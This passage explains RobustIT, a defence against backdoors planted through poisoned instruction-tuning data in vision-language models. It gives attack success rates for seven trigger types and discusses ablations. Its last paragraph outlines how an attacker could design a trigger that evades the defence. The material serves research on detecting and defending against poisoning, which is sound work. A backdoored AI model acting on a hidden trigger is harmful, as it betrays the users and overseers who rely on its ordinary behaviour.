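A defender who controls the original training can try to stop the model from learning the backdoor. Xun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Anti-Backdoor Instruction Tuning in LVLMs*, propose a way to do this called RobustIT, which doesn't require the defender to know which examples are poisoned or what the trigger looks like.

RobustIT makes two changes to instruction tuning. The first penalises the adapter $H$ for giving different outputs for a picture and an altered copy:

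$$\lVert H(x)-H(A(x))\rVert^2,$$

where $A$ randomly changes the colours or mirrors the picture. A similar term covers text with dropped or replaced words. The second change keeps a running average of how strongly each feature channel responds and switches off the half with the strongest responses. Xun and colleagues reason that triggers produce unusually sharp activations.

The RobustIT experiments used Otter, a relative of OpenFlamingo with a language model of about one billion parameters, and poisoned 1% of the training data. The table compares the attack success rate (ASR) after ordinary tuning and after tuning with RobustIT. The TrojVQA and VL-Trojan attacks combine image and text triggers.

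| Trigger | Flickr30k | COCO |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | 13.9% → 0.0% | 15.6% → 0.9% |
| SIG stripes | 26.7% → 0.0% | 32.3% → 0.9% |
| Blended | 90.6% → 0.8% | 95.4% → 0.9% |
| ISSBA | 84.8% → 0.0% | 81.4% → 0.9% |
| FTrojan | 60.9% → 0.1% | 60.5% → 1.1% |
| TrojVQA | 99.0% → 0.1% | 98.6% → 0.9% |
| VL-Trojan | 97.2% → 3.4% | 99.1% → 0.4% |

A model trained on clean data already had an attack success rate (ASR) of 1.2% on the COCO test, so the remaining ASRs there are no higher than the background rate. The patch and stripe results are weak evidence for the defence, because the model had barely learned these triggers under ordinary tuning. The cartoon, ISSBA and FTrojan results are much stronger evidence. Caption quality generally held up, and training took only 14% longer.

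It is less clear why RobustIT works. The first penalty should encourage the adapter to treat a Hello Kitty trigger and its mirror image alike, since both show Hello Kitty. In the classifier experiments by Li's group, training on mirrored triggers made the backdoor more robust. Yet in a test against VL-Trojan on COCO, this penalty alone cut the ASR from 81.9% to 3.3%. The penalty may work by limiting the adapter's response to fine detail in general.

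Switching off channels alone cut the ASR to 8.0%, and the two changes together cut it to 0.6%. The second method's ASR ranged from 1.1% to 24.6% depending on how slowly the running average updated. The undefended ASR in this test is 17 points below the 99.1% in the main COCO results for the same attack, and Xun and colleagues don't explain the gap.

None of the seven attacks was designed to withstand RobustIT. An attacker who knew about the defence could choose a mirror-symmetric grey pattern, which the colour changes and flips would alter very little, and spread it across channels that respond weakly.
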